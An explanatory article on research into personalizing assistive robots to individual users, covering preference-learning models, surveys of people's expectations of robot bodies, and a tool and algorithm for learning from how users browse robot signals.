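# Stefanos Nikolaidis, Nathan Dennler and Maja Matarić on personalizing assistive robots

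## The researchers and the problem of individual preference

Personalization in assistive robotics means fitting a robot's appearance and behavior to the person it helps. Stefanos Nikolaidis, Maja Matarić and Nathan Dennler (Nathaniel on his papers) have published together on the subject since 2021, when all three were at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. Their joint work includes surveys of what people expect of a robot when they see its body, a tool that lets users design a robot's sounds and movements, and algorithms that estimate users' preferences from the robot behaviors they try out or rank.

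Roboticists divide assistive robots by the kind of help they give. A physically assistive robot moves or handles things. It might be an arm that feeds someone or hands over a cup, or an exoskeleton that supports walking. A socially assistive robot helps mainly through social interaction. It might coach a patient through stroke exercises or encourage a child who is learning a skill, without touching either of them. Matarić and David Feil-Seifer defined the term "socially assistive robot" in 2005. Personal taste matters for both kinds, though in different ways. Physical help often has an objective goal, such as delivering a cup, and people differ over how the robot should do it. Social help depends mostly on the robot's manner, because a patient who finds a coach irritating is likely to stop working with it.

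### The three researchers

Matarić had spent two decades working on socially assistive robots for rehabilitation, education and therapy. In *Personalizing Interactions*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, she argued that engineers often fail to recognize the right problem. She said stroke patients can work out how to do their exercises but are put off because the exercises are boring and often stigmatizing, and remind them that they are not well. Her CV (Matarić, 2025) lists her as a Distinguished Professor at USC, currently on sabbatical, and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind since August 2023.

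Nikolaidis's background is in physical collaboration between people and machines. According to the ICAROS lab's *Stefanos Nikolaidis*, he took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and is now an associate professor at USC. He founded the lab, whose full name is Interactive and Collaborative Autonomous Robotics, in 2018. In 2022 the life sciences company Agilent gave him an award for his work on human-robot collaboration in manufacturing. A Daily Trojan profile from that time, *Humans and robots*, also mentions research on trust and on stroke rehabilitation. Dawson (2023) described him and his doctoral student Heramb Nemlekar as trying to teach robots to predict what people prefer in assembly tasks. In both this factory work and the later work in the home, the robot has to guess what a particular person wants from limited evidence.

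Dennler combined the two lines of work. Nikolaidis and Matarić both advised his doctorate, which he finished in 2024 with a dissertation titled *Physical and Social Adaptation for Assistive Robotic Interactions*. His CV next lists work as a machine learning engineer at Uber and, from September 2025, a postdoctoral position in Andreea Bobu's CLEAR Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group's most recent paper lists him at MIT and his former advisers at USC.

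The joint papers began in 2021 with two specific jobs: a non-verbal communication game for people with cerebral palsy and a robot arm that combs hair. In 2023 the three published their survey of "design metaphors" (the familiar things, such as a dog or a child, that a robot's body calls to mind), a method that uses a robot arm to measure how much people neglect one arm after a stroke, and the signal design tool. According to Dennler's publication list, the work turned to learning algorithms in 2024, with a short paper on what can be learned from users' browsing and a conference paper on users' experience of ranking robot behaviors. The full paper on browsing followed in March 2025. The latest paper, *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), returns to ranking with a new algorithm, CMA-ES-IG. It is a journal manuscript with a 2025 copyright line, which the group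 released in March 2026.

### Why one behavior does not suit everyone

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, use a wheeled robot that finds lost items at home to explain the problem. A longtime dog owner who sees the search as a game of fetch might like the robot to dart about as if following a scent, bark when it finds the keys and act happy afterwards. Another user, more used to smart devices, wants it to scan the room methodically and chime when it finds them. Both robots work, but a manufacturer that ships only one will disappoint some users and cannot know before the sale which ones. The same problem arises with physical help. *Improving through Interaction* gives the example of a robot that hands things over. Some people want the item as fast as possible, and others prefer a more cautious motion.

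These are illustrations, and real users might differ much less. Recent evidence from other groups suggests that they do differ, within limits. In a 2026 paper from the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera had people teach a robot arm household tasks such as putting a dish into a dishwasher. The arm estimated each person's preferred motion over several rounds, then tried to reuse the estimate on a new task such as closing the dishwasher. Ten people took part in a first study with a limited set of options, and twenty took part in the main study. Preferences varied between people and between tasks, most clearly in how smooth a motion people wanted. People preferred the arm to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations.

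*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a press release from the publisher, ELSP, concludes that preferences "should be highly individualized". In the abstract, which is more qualified, Hertel and colleagues report preferences specific to individual users and tasks, but also trends that users shared, such as the desire for smooth motion. A manufacturer could build a shared trend into every robot without asking users about it. The study covered only short tasks with one type of robot, an arm.

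In a second experiment, reported in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 volunteers to prepare a patient's tray in a simulated hospital storeroom, once with each of two versions of a robot. One version followed the person around and kept offering help. If the person talked to it while facing away, it could ask them to look at it. The other stayed back and stepped in only when asked or when the situation suggested the person needed help. Fourteen people preferred the insistent version, fifteen preferred the restrained one, and three had no clear preference. The reasons participants gave are better evidence of a real difference than the even split, which would look much the same if 32 indifferent people had chosen at random. Those who chose the restrained robot stressed autonomy and reduced pressure, while those who chose the insistent one described companionship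 in an unfamiliar place.

Preferences also vary with disability. UW CREATE (2024), an accessibility research center at the University of Washington, reported a study of interfaces for steering an assistive robot remotely. No single layout satisfied all users, and participants with and without motor impairments had significantly different preferences. A robot tuned on volunteers without motor impairments may therefore suit its intended users poorly.

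Fitting a separate model to each person requires feedback from that person, but people give little feedback and make mistakes. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), Kim and three co-authors tested a method that learns a set of representative reward functions from many people's preferences. When feedback was sparse and noisy, it outperformed methods that fit each user separately. This is evidence against building every user's model from scratch, though the method still assumes that users fall into different groups.

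How much people's preferences differ also depends on the robot's task. Dennler and colleagues studied robot signals, such as the sound and movement that mean "I have found it", partly because people's tastes in signals vary so much. They note that users tend to converge on a few effective behaviors in purely functional tasks. Personalization therefore has more to offer than usual in their test case, and its benefits there may not carry over to a functional task such as loading a dishwasher.

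### A model of one person's preferences

The group's learning algorithms share a simple mathematical model. A behavior is one complete thing the robot can do, such as a gesture, a sound or an arm movement. Its raw form is a long sequence of states and actions, such as the frames of a video or the joint angles of an arm. This is far too much data to learn from with a handful of answers, so a function, Φ (phi), condenses each behavior into a short list of numbers called features. An engineer can pick the features, for example the closest distance between the arm and an obstacle, or a program can learn them from data.

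Each user has a list of weights, ω (omega), with one weight per feature. A positive weight means that the user likes more of the feature and a negative weight that the user likes less. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the behavior's reward, a single score for how much this user likes it:

R = ω · Φ

The formula that assigns these scores is the user's reward function. Nobody can observe it directly and the user could not write it down, so the robot has to infer it from the user's choices. In the 2025 paper, the three researchers tried neural networks as well as this weighted sum. In the later work, Dennler and colleagues use only the weighted sum. They reason that the features can be as complex as necessary, so the last step can stay simple.

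People do not always choose the behavior they like best, especially when two are close. The Bradley-Terry rule, which Bianconi (2025) calls the de facto standard model for learning from comparisons, allows for this by turning the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(user prefers behavior 1 to behavior 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows.

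As a constructed example of the rule, suppose the item-finding robot's behaviors are scored on two features, how dog-like they are and how loud they are. A bark scores (1, 1) and a chime scores (0, 0.5). User A likes dog-like behavior and mildly dislikes noise, with weights (2, −1). User B dislikes dog-like behavior and does not care about noise, with weights (−1, 0).

| | Reward of bark | Reward of chime | Difference (bark − chime) | Likely choice |
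|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.5 | bark, probability 0.82 |
| User B | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 | chime, probability 0.73 |

User A usually picks the bark, because A likes dogs more than A dislikes loud noises. Under the model, A still picks the chime about one time in five. Larger weights make a user's choices more consistent. If A's weights doubled to (4, −2), A would have the same preferences but would pick the bark with probability 0.95.

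A robot has to infer a user's weights from the user's choices, and many different weights can explain a single choice. A hypothetical user C, with weights (−1, 4), dislikes dog-like behavior but wants a robot that is easy to hear. Like A, C prefers the bark to the chime, with probability 0.73, so a robot that had seen only that choice could not tell the two users apart. It could distinguish them better by offering a quiet bark, with features (1, 0), against the chime. A would choose the quiet bark with probability 0.92, while C would choose the chime with probability 0.95. What a robot can learn depends heavily on which behaviors it shows, and CMA-ES-IG is a method for selecting them.

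The model uses the same features for all users, and only the weights differ from person to person. If the features leave out something a user cares about, the model can't learn that preference, however many answers the user gives. The model also assumes that every behavior on offer completes the task without errors, so that a choice reflects only taste. In a home, a user may have to choose between a robot that is more charming and one that finds the keys more often.

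### Preferences, values and needs

The three researchers describe the purpose of personalization differently. Matarić considers it necessary for the help to work at all. "Personalization is why these interventions work," she told Communications of the ACM, because a robot has to find out what someone needs at that moment. Nikolaidis's ICAROS lab sets out a mission of everyday usefulness in *ICAROS Group Members*, with robots that keep adapting to people at home and at work. Dennler has the broadest aim. He writes on his website that he wants users to be able to adapt generic robots to their "preferences, values, and needs", and an earlier version of his CV adds that a robot's intended users should define the goals of assistance.

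A preference ranks one option above another, such as one gesture over another. A value, such as privacy, independence or dignity, is a standard by which a person judges many options, including ones not yet offered. People can also act against their values. Roboticists often blur the two terms. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, uses "value alignment" to describe learning how people like their household tasks done. *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot to Preserve the Dignity of Older Adults*, a Tufts University dissertation, deals with values in the stricter sense, because its concern is that a robot may help an older person and still impinge on that person's dignity and autonomy.

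The model R = ω · Φ represents preferences as a weighted sum of features. It could include a value such as privacy only as another feature, and only if the behaviors on offer differed in it. If every robot in a study records video, or none does, the participants' choices carry no information about privacy. Even with a privacy feature, the model lets any feature compensate for any other, so a sufficiently appealing bark would outweigh a camera in the bedroom. No finite weight can represent the preference of someone who would refuse the camera whatever else the robot offered.

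This gap appeared in the hospital experiment. On a five-point scale of intrusiveness, which included a question about whether the robot respected the participant's autonomy, the insistent robot averaged 2.88 and the restrained one 1.91. Yet nearly half the participants preferred the insistent robot, and Hriscu and colleagues report that people who preferred it acknowledged that it was more intrusive. A reward function fitted to their choices would correctly predict that they want the insistent robot again, but it would not capture their reservations about it.

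Matarić stresses that what a person needs depends on their state on a given day, whereas the model treats a user's weights as fixed while it learns them. She also lists ethics, safety and privacy as hard questions alongside personalization, and worries that vulnerable people will become more isolated if others tell them to rely on their robot. A robot that fits its user perfectly could make that isolation worse.

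Personalization may still support independence in a way the formula doesn't capture. Dennler and colleagues review earlier studies which found that people can feel a loss of agency when a physically assistive robot does everything by itself, and that their view of such systems improved when they could personalize them. On this view, the act of teaching the robot matters, as well as the weights it learns. Researchers have to ask users whether they feel more in control, because a robot can predict someone's choices accurately without that person feeling in charge of it.

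## What surveys show about expectations from a robot's appearance

People form expectations of a robot from its body before it does anything. In Cosmos' *Pleased to meet you*, Dennler explains that a robot's design metaphor, the familiar thing it reminds people of, anchors what they expect of it. The computer desktop, a well-known design metaphor from outside robotics, resembles a real desk, so new users could guess that they should sort their documents into folders.

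In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, a review of 65 studies, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) apply the idea to robots. They describe a robot's embodiment, or physical body, by its main metaphor and its level of abstraction, meaning how loosely the body follows that metaphor. Abstraction is a continuous scale, but metaphors such as cat, dog and person have no natural order. Kuri, a robot with only a few human features, is much more abstract than Mesmer, a realistic humanoid, though both use the human metaphor. The metaphor matters to designers because it affects what people expect a robot to do. For example, people are more likely to expect speech from a humanoid with a mouth than from a bird-like robot with a beak.

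People dismiss a robot as useless if they expect too little of it and are disappointed if they expect too much. Engineers can change a robot's software quickly, but a new body takes much longer to develop, so a manufacturer has to decide most of the body's design before the sale.

### Three surveys of 165 robots

To measure these expectations, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues built a dataset of 165 existing robots called MUFaSAA (Metaphors for Understanding Functional and Social Anticipated Affordances), which they described in *Design Metaphors for Understanding User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (2021; journal version 2023). They collected the robots in June 2020 from a robotics website and Google searches, and kept those that people could see as social, for example as able to express emotion or show a personality. Each robot had one picture with a front and a side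 view on a white background, and a silhouette of a person or a hand for scale.

The participants were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each saw up to five robots. In the first survey, 382 people gave each robot two to five metaphors, which were specific people, animals, plants, characters or objects it looked like. In the second, 803 people rated each robot's social qualities, such as warmth, competence and discomfort, as well as how much they liked it and how much it was "like me". In the third, 805 people rated what each robot could probably do, judged how literally it followed its metaphors, and listed tasks that would suit it. After the researchers removed careless answers, each of the two rating surveys had about 19 ratings per robot.

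The first survey produced 199 metaphors, from "a person" and "a vacuum cleaner" to "a bowling pin". Thirty-eight of them were robots from popular media, such as WALL-E, so people's expectations of real machines come partly from films. The researchers then classified each robot by the majority of its top three metaphors, which gave 46 human-like, 28 animal-like and 91 mechanical robots. To check these groups, they looked up human-likeness ratings for 86 of the robots in another database. The human-like group averaged 47.87, the animal-like group 30.61 and the mechanical group 23.58.

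### Differences between human-like, animal-like and mechanical robots

The table gives average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The last column gives the fraction of the variation in individual ratings that the robot's category accounts for.

| Expected quality | Human-like | Animal-like | Mechanical | Effect of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.83 | 0.005 |
| Competence | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.016 |
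| Discomfort | −0.31 | −0.73 | −0.57 | 0.010 |
| Perception (seeing, hearing, interpreting) | 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.053 |
| Touch and mobility | −0.22 | −0.84 | −0.58 | 0.019 |
| Non-verbal expression | −0.33 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 0.032 |

One of these figures, −.84 for the touch and mobility of animal-like robots, corrects an apparent misprint. The authors' copy of the paper has .84, but its text ranks these robots lowest of the three groups, which fits only −.84. The same copy describes mechanical robots as less expressive than animal-like ones, although the averages show them as slightly more expressive.

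The clearest difference is in perception. People expect a human-like robot to see, hear and interpret more than other robots do, and rate it about 1.1 points above an animal-like one. Designers who give a robot a human shape can therefore expect users to assume that it notices things. But the robot's category accounts for only about 5% of the variation in perception ratings, and half a percent for warmth. These differences are statistically significant because the surveys were large, but they would help little in predicting what a particular person expects from a particular robot.

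Some of the paper's design advice goes further than these numbers support. Participants often suggested animal-like robots as companions, and Dennler and colleagues link this to a tendency for people to see such robots as "comforting and warm". The averages support "comforting" better than "warm". Human-like robots have the highest average for warmth, though their small lead over animal-like robots is not significant. All three averages are below zero, so raters on the whole did not associate any of the groups with warmth. Animal-like robots stand out for their low discomfort ratings. That is a reason to choose one for a user who might find a humanoid unsettling, but it does not show that the user will find the robot affectionate.

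The researchers also suggest removing the mouth from a robot that should not look friendly, because they found that mouths increased perceived warmth. But the surveys compared different robots, not the same robot with and without a mouth, and the robots with mouths may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more detailed faces. A designer could easily test the suggestion by editing the mouth out of one picture.

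### Literal likeness, height and expected tasks

Specific metaphors are more informative about people's expectations than the three broad groups are. Robots that reminded people of a baby averaged −0.45 for perception, compared with 0.67 for a toddler and 1.23 for "a person". All of these metaphors are in the human-like group, so a designer who knew only the group would miss a difference of almost 1.7 points.

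The effect of a more literal likeness depends on what the robot resembles. For the metaphor "a person", the fitted line for expected touch and mobility rises by 0.26 with each step on the nine-point scale from abstract to literal, from about −1.2 to 0.8. For "a toy", the line for expected perception falls by the same amount per step, from about 2.2 to 0.1. Participants expected more perception and expression from more dog-like robots, but only more touch and mobility from more cat-like ones. Dennler and colleagues suggest that Americans see dogs as attentive to their owners and cats as more passive but dexterous. The fitted lines leave most of the variation unexplained (84% for the expected mobility of person-like robots and 92% for the expected perception of toy-like ones), and the same participants judged both the likeness and the abilities.

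The researchers also coded physical details of each robot, such as its number of arms, its main color and whether it had a mouth. To find out which details helped predict a rating, they compared each one with randomly shuffled copies of itself. A detail that predicts no better than its shuffled copies is probably useless. The researchers set a lenient threshold for this test because the analysis was exploratory. Height passed for 11 of the 13 ratings, more than any other detail. People expected taller robots to be more competent and to have a higher social rank, but also found them more discomforting and liked them less. Features other than height may help explain these ratings. The robots' heights cluster around 25 and 150 centimeters, so the comparison is largely between tabletop devices and person-sized machines, which differ in much more than height.

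Helping at home was among the two tasks participants suggested most often for 39 of the mechanical robots and 19 of the human-like ones. Companionship was among the top two for 16 of the 28 animal-like robots. Few participants suggested health-related tasks, although some mentioned older people and people with disabilities as users. A robot rehabilitation coach may therefore have to explain its purpose, since people are unlikely to guess it from the robot's body.

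### Averages that hide a split

Across the 165 robots, those that people felt closer to tended to be better liked. The correlation between a robot's average ratings for "like me" and for liking was .63, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Discomfort was more strongly related to liking, with a correlation of −.74, so robots that caused more discomfort tended to be liked less. Liking had no significant correlation with any of the three expected abilities, so these results give designers no reason to expect that making a robot look more capable will make people like it more.

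Part of this contrast could come from the method. The same people rated liking and closeness within a minute or two, so a generally favorable impression could have raised both ratings, while different people rated the abilities in a separate survey. The method can't explain all of it, because expected social rank, which was rated in the second survey along with liking and closeness, correlated at about .6 with each ability. The correlations also compare robots, not people, so they do not establish that a person who feels closer to a robot than others do will also like it more.

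The finding most relevant to personalization concerns disagreement about a single robot. Suppose ten people rate a robot 2 out of 9 for "like me" and ten others rate it 8. The average is 5, a rating nobody gave. To look for such splits, Dennler and colleagues fitted two statistical models to each robot's ratings. The first treats a rating as one plus the number of heads in eight flips of a weighted coin, so the ratings cluster around a single value. The second has two coins with different weights, one for people who identify with the robot and one for people who don't, and estimates the size of each group. The researchers chose the second model only if it was more than ten times as likely as the first, on a measure that accounts for its greater flexibility.

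Dividing people into two groups fitted the data better for 106 robots, while treating them as one group fitted better for 60. (These add up to 166, but the dataset contains 165 robots.) Animal-like robots were the most likely to divide people. The researchers interpret the result as people forming ingroups and outgroups, with some seeing a robot as one of their own kind and others seeing it as foreign.

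However, the one-coin model fits well only when ratings cluster near their average. With an average of 5, it puts 93% of ratings between 3 and 7. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 9, only 56% would fall in that range, and the two-coin model would fit better even though there were no separate groups. The result is therefore good evidence that people disagree widely about most of these robots, but weaker evidence that they form exactly two groups. Some of the disagreement may also come from different readings of the question, since one person may take "like me" to be about personality and another may answer literally that a machine is nothing like them.

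Either way, an average rating is a poor guide to how an individual will relate to a robot. The analysis does not identify who falls on which side, so a manufacturer could not use it to match a body to a customer and would have to ask the customer instead.

### Predicting expectations from a picture

A designer might want to know what people will expect of a new robot without running another survey. In *Singing the Body Electric* (2024; presented at a workshop in 2023), Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić trained a model to predict the average ratings in MUFaSAA. They described each robot in three ways: 59 hand-coded details, numbers that an image-recognition network computed from its picture, and numbers that the language model BERT computed from its three metaphors. They trained the model on 95% of the robots, predicted the ratings of the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every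 robot's ratings once.

The prediction worked best for touch and mobility. Guessing the dataset's average for every robot gave a mean squared error of 1.42, and combining pictures with hand-coded details reduced it to 0.337. The typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.6 on the rating scale. For warmth, the mean squared error fell less, from 0.208 to 0.135 with all three descriptions combined. Both people and image networks can detect wheels and arms in a picture, but warmth has fewer visible signs.

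The metaphors alone gave no significant improvement on any of the six ratings. Their error for touch and mobility was 1.390, almost the same as for guessing the average. Dennler and colleagues suggest that a language model trained only on text lacks information about how the named things move and handle objects. BERT dates from 2018, so a current model might extract more from the same words. Even so, the result limits how useful metaphors are. "A vacuum cleaner" and "a kiosk" are both mechanical, but only the vacuum cleaner moves around. The three categories differ by at most 0.62 points in average expected mobility, much less than individual robots do.

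The model did about as well with pictures alone as with hand-coded details, so a designer wouldn't need to code a new robot's details by hand. But it predicts an average over many raters. A designer could use it to learn whether most people will overestimate what a robot can do, but not to identify which people won't.

### Changing the voice, clothing or face

The second survey found that people were more likely to see human-like robots as masculine or feminine than animal-like ones. A robot's owner can change its voice or clothing much more easily than its body, and *Designing Robot Identity* (Dennler, Kian and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) looked at how voice and clothing affect this impression in three online studies. In the first, 65 people judged robot voices that varied in speaker and pitch. In the second, 93 people judged clothing for a robot working as a medical professional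 or a hotel receptionist. The third combined voices and clothing in videos of both jobs, with 273 participants.

Voice and clothing each reliably changed the robot's perceived gender, and the job affected it too. The effects of voice and clothing were not additive, so a designer can't predict the result of combining them by testing each separately. The same problem could arise in the preference model R = ω · Φ, which adds up weighted features. If a user likes a voice only on a robot dressed a certain way, the model needs an extra feature for that combination. The study measured how people perceived the robot, not which version they wanted, so it does not establish how often preferences depend on such combinations.

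Meeting people's expectations may also be the wrong goal for a robot's perceived gender. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which participants more readily accepted a masculine robot for security work and a feminine one for healthcare. A company that followed those ratings would build robots that repeat the stereotype. They also cite a UNESCO report that criticized voice assistants with feminine voices as eager to please and tolerant of abuse. They propose that users, including people from marginalized groups, evaluate and change such design choices themselves. Some users may still want the stereotyped version, and the researchers' method has no rule for weighing that wish against its effect on other people.

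Yip and Macdonald (2026), from another research group, used augmented-reality headsets in *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?* to lay different combinations of faces and voices over a Qoobo, an animal-like robot shaped like a cushion with a swinging tail. According to the University of Glasgow's account in Robohub, *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), 24 volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed emotion, how much empathy they evoked and how appropriate they seemed. Because the body stayed the same, differences in the rankings came from the faces and voices. This is an advantage over the MUFaSAA surveys, in which the robots all differed from one another in many ways at once.

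Animal-like faces and sounds did well on the animal-like body, and anime-style faces did equally well. No face or voice appealed to everyone. Pet owners were more likely than other volunteers to treat the animal-like versions as real pets and the robot-like versions as machines. With only 24 people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company could ask customers whether they own pets before choosing a face.

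The volunteers also said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important to them, yet this had little influence on which designs they preferred. They liked animal sounds more than human sounds, even though they found human sounds easier to read. A robot that learned from their rankings would choose differently from one that followed their stated priorities. The rankings may be the better guide to what people enjoy in a short session, but clear emotions could matter more to someone who lives with the robot.

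### What ratings of pictures can show

Dennler and colleagues describe the MUFaSAA results as "priors on robot expectation before interaction occurs". In statistics, a prior is an initial estimate that is revised as evidence comes in. The surveys measured people's initial expectations but not how strongly they held them. Someone who expects a humanoid to hear well might drop that expectation after one failed command or keep it through weeks of them. Nobody in the surveys used a robot, so the data can't distinguish between these cases.

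The pictures also left out movement, sound and setting. A robot that looks competent on a white background may look out of place in a bedroom. As next steps, Dennler and colleagues recommend video, virtual reality, and trials in places such as museums and schools.

The sample also limits the findings, because it leaned toward young, white, college-educated Americans and many metaphors depend on culture. Few participants are likely to have been recovering from a stroke or living with dementia, and people who need help may judge a robot's body differently from people who imagine it as a gadget. The answers are also several years old. *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* appeared as a preprint in January 2022, before ChatGPT made fluent conversation with a machine familiar, and people may now expect even a simple-looking robot to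 talk.

The surveys are most useful for choosing a starting point. A company can compare several bodies, rule out those that lead people to expect abilities the robot lacks, and see where people are likely to disagree. The average rating for expected mobility is a sensible first guess about a new user, because what people expect depends heavily on features they can all see. For "like me", few people may hold the average view, and a robot that started from it would have to learn whether its user's rating is higher or lower.

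## Design sessions in which users make a robot's signals

In *The RoSiD Tool*, Dennler, Delgado and colleagues (2024) had 25 USC students design a robot's signals, the combinations of picture, sound and movement that show what the robot is doing. The students put the signals together in a program called the Robot Signal Design tool, or RoSiD. Their designs show what people would choose if they could change a robot, while surveys with pictures record only what people expect of it. Records of how the students browsed later became the training data for CLEA (contrastive learning from exploratory actions), the group's method for learning which features of a behavior matter to people.

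### Four signals for a Kuri robot

The students designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled home robot, which was to help them find things around a room. The researchers added a screen and a backpack with a pouch. Each student made four signals:

- *Idle*: the robot is ready for a command.
- *Searching*: the robot is looking for the item.
- *Has item*: the item is in the pouch.
- *Has information*: the robot has found the item but cannot bring it, so the person has to follow.

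Kuri repeats the first two every ten seconds and plays the others once. Every signal consists of a video on the screen, a sound and a head movement. The students could choose from 5,912 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, which allow about ten billion combinations. (The CLEA paper gives 5,192 videos, so one of the two figures probably has swapped digits.)

RoSiD gives users two ways to look through this library. In a query, the user sees three options and picks the best one or rejects them all. In the search view, the user can scroll through up to a hundred options, filter them by keyword, and try any of them on the robot. Researchers in human-computer interaction call this exploratory search. It suits people who don't yet know what they want or what the system can do, whereas answering a query requires them to be able to judge the options already. The students could use either view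 for as long as they liked, and most leaned toward one of them.

Afterwards the students used the robot with their own signals, while an experimenter steered it. To keep them occupied, the researchers gave them a word search with some words missing from the list. The missing words were on labels attached to objects in the room, so the students had to send Kuri to find them. One object, a stapler, was too big for the pouch and stood out of sight, so the robot had to use the "has information" signal.

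### Results from the 25 students

Every student made four signals they liked. They gave the tool a median score of 75 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Dennler and colleagues found that the scores were significantly higher than a benchmark of 65, though that benchmark is slightly low, since the average usually quoted for the scale is 68.

Students took longer to design their first signal than the later three, whose design times did not differ significantly. The type of signal had no significant effect on design time. The researchers conclude that the tool is quick to learn. Tiredness or a wish to finish could also have shortened the later designs, but design times would then probably have kept falling after the second signal.

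The researchers also tested whether other people's designs make good first suggestions. For each student, they took the choices that the other 24 had made for the same signal, sorted them into three groups of similar items and drew one item at random from each group. They compared these three with three random items from the library. The alignment score here is the cosine similarity, from −1 to 1, between the features of the student's final choice and those of the closest suggestion. Suggestions from other students scored higher than random ones by .117 for videos, .141 for sounds and .132 for head movements.

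These gains suggest that tastes overlap even for signals, where the researchers expected people to differ a great deal. A manufacturer could therefore start new owners with popular designs. But the researchers calculated the scores after the sessions, so no student saw the improved suggestions. It is unknown whether a gain of this size would save anyone time.

A larger gap is that nobody used a robot with standard signals for comparison. Dennler and colleagues left this to future work, and no such study seems to have followed. Dennler's CV of March 2025 lists none, and the 2026 paper compares ways of choosing what users rank, not personal signals with generic ones. The item-finding task alone could not have shown whether personal signals work better, because every student collected every item. A harder version could give each person their own signals for half the session and another student's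 for the other half, and measure how quickly they respond. This would also separate the benefit of signals that suit the person from the benefit of signals that are carefully made.

Other people in the home may not understand personal signals. A student who has just chosen a sound for "has information" knows what it means, but a visitor or a nurse doesn't. In their review of the field, *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction*, Yang and Guadarrama Olvera (2024) found various positive effects of personalization, while possible negative effects seemed to need more study. Researchers could measure this negative effect with the method Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) used in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, where they showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to predict what it would do next. Each video had no signal, one signal, several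 signals that agreed, or several that conflicted.

### How CLEA learns from browsing

The group's model of preferences is only as good as its features, and engineers who choose them by hand may miss some that matter to users. A neural network can learn features from the recordings alone, but it may group pictures by layout rather than meaning. People can also label data for the network, for example by judging which behaviors are similar, but this is tedious and doesn't bring them any closer to a robot they like.

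Dennler and colleagues realized that people already produce usable labels when they browse robot behaviors for their own purposes. An exploratory action is a user's decision to try one behavior on the robot and pass over others. CLEA turns these decisions into features.

1. It takes a set of options that one user saw and divides it into the behaviors the user tried and those the user ignored. If the user saw sounds A, B, C and D and played B and D on the robot, then B and D form the tried set and A and C the ignored set.
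2. It draws a triplet, which consists of two behaviors from one set and one from the other. Half the time the pair comes from the tried set, and half the time from the ignored set.
3. It computes a loss, a number that is high when the pair lie far apart in the feature space or the third behavior lies too close to them.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with triplets from all the users.

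For a pair A and P and a third behavior N, the loss is

L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two behaviors' features. The margin α sets how much farther away N has to be than P. Because it makes no difference which member of the pair comes first, CLEA computes the loss once from each member's point of view and adds the two results.

This constructed example uses a single feature and a margin of 2. A user has tried two head movements, which the network places at 0 and 1, and ignored a third. The table gives the loss with the ignored movement at 1.5 and after the network moves it to 4.

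| Measured from | Ignored movement at 1.5 | Ignored movement at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tried movement at 0 | 1 − 2.25 + 2 = 0.75 | 1 − 16 + 2 = −13, counted as 0 |
| Tried movement at 1 | 1 − 0.25 + 2 = 2.75 | 1 − 9 + 2 = −6, counted as 0 |
| Total loss | 3.5 | 0 |

The loss reaches 0 when the ignored movement is at about 2.73, so pushing it farther away doesn't lower the loss any further. The researchers used a margin of 2 for head movements and 0.1 for videos and sounds. They chose the values that worked best on the students' answers to the three-option queries.

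In practice, changing the network to move one behavior also shifts similar ones, so the network does best by learning distinctions that hold across many triplets and many people. CLEA provides only the features, so a new user's weights still have to come from that user's choices.

A weakness of this scheme is that people ignore things for different reasons. Two ignored sounds may have nothing in common except that neither interested the user, and one may have been so far down the list that the user never reached it. Half the triplets still pull two ignored behaviors together. People also tried things just to see what the robot could do. The researchers tried giving more weight to later choices, which might be more informative, but this did not improve the results overall.

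### What browsing adds to the data

The browsing data come from the RoSiD sessions. The participants in the two papers match in number, age range, median age and self-described gender. They are almost certainly the same 25 people, so the papers should count as one sample.

On average, each student answered about 15 queries at 27 seconds each and performed about 73 exploratory actions at 9 seconds each. Browsing gave nearly five times as many data points in about one and a half times as long (654 seconds compared with 415). An exploratory action is weaker evidence than an answer to a query, because it shows only that something looked worth trying. But collecting it requires nothing extra from the researchers, since the students were browsing anyway.

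### A test with 42 new people

Dennler and colleagues recruited 42 more students, who did not design signals, to find out whether the features work for other people. Each student ranked behaviors of one type (videos, sounds or head movements) for one signal, five behaviors at a time over ten rounds. The fifth and tenth rounds brought back winners from earlier rounds, so the last round produced an overall favorite.

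The researchers compared seven sets of features. Four did not use the browsing data: an untrained network with random settings, large pretrained networks for video and sound, an autoencoder, and a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to compress a recording into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original, and the variational kind also keeps those numbers in a standard distribution. The other three sets were CLEA alone and CLEA combined with each kind of autoencoder.

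One test measured how well a neural network could predict a person's choice between two behaviors after training on 70% of that person's data. Guessing would be right half the time. With CLEA plus an autoencoder, the network was right about 97% of the time for videos, 95% for sounds and 98% for head movements. For videos and sounds, this was significantly better than any method that didn't use browsing data.

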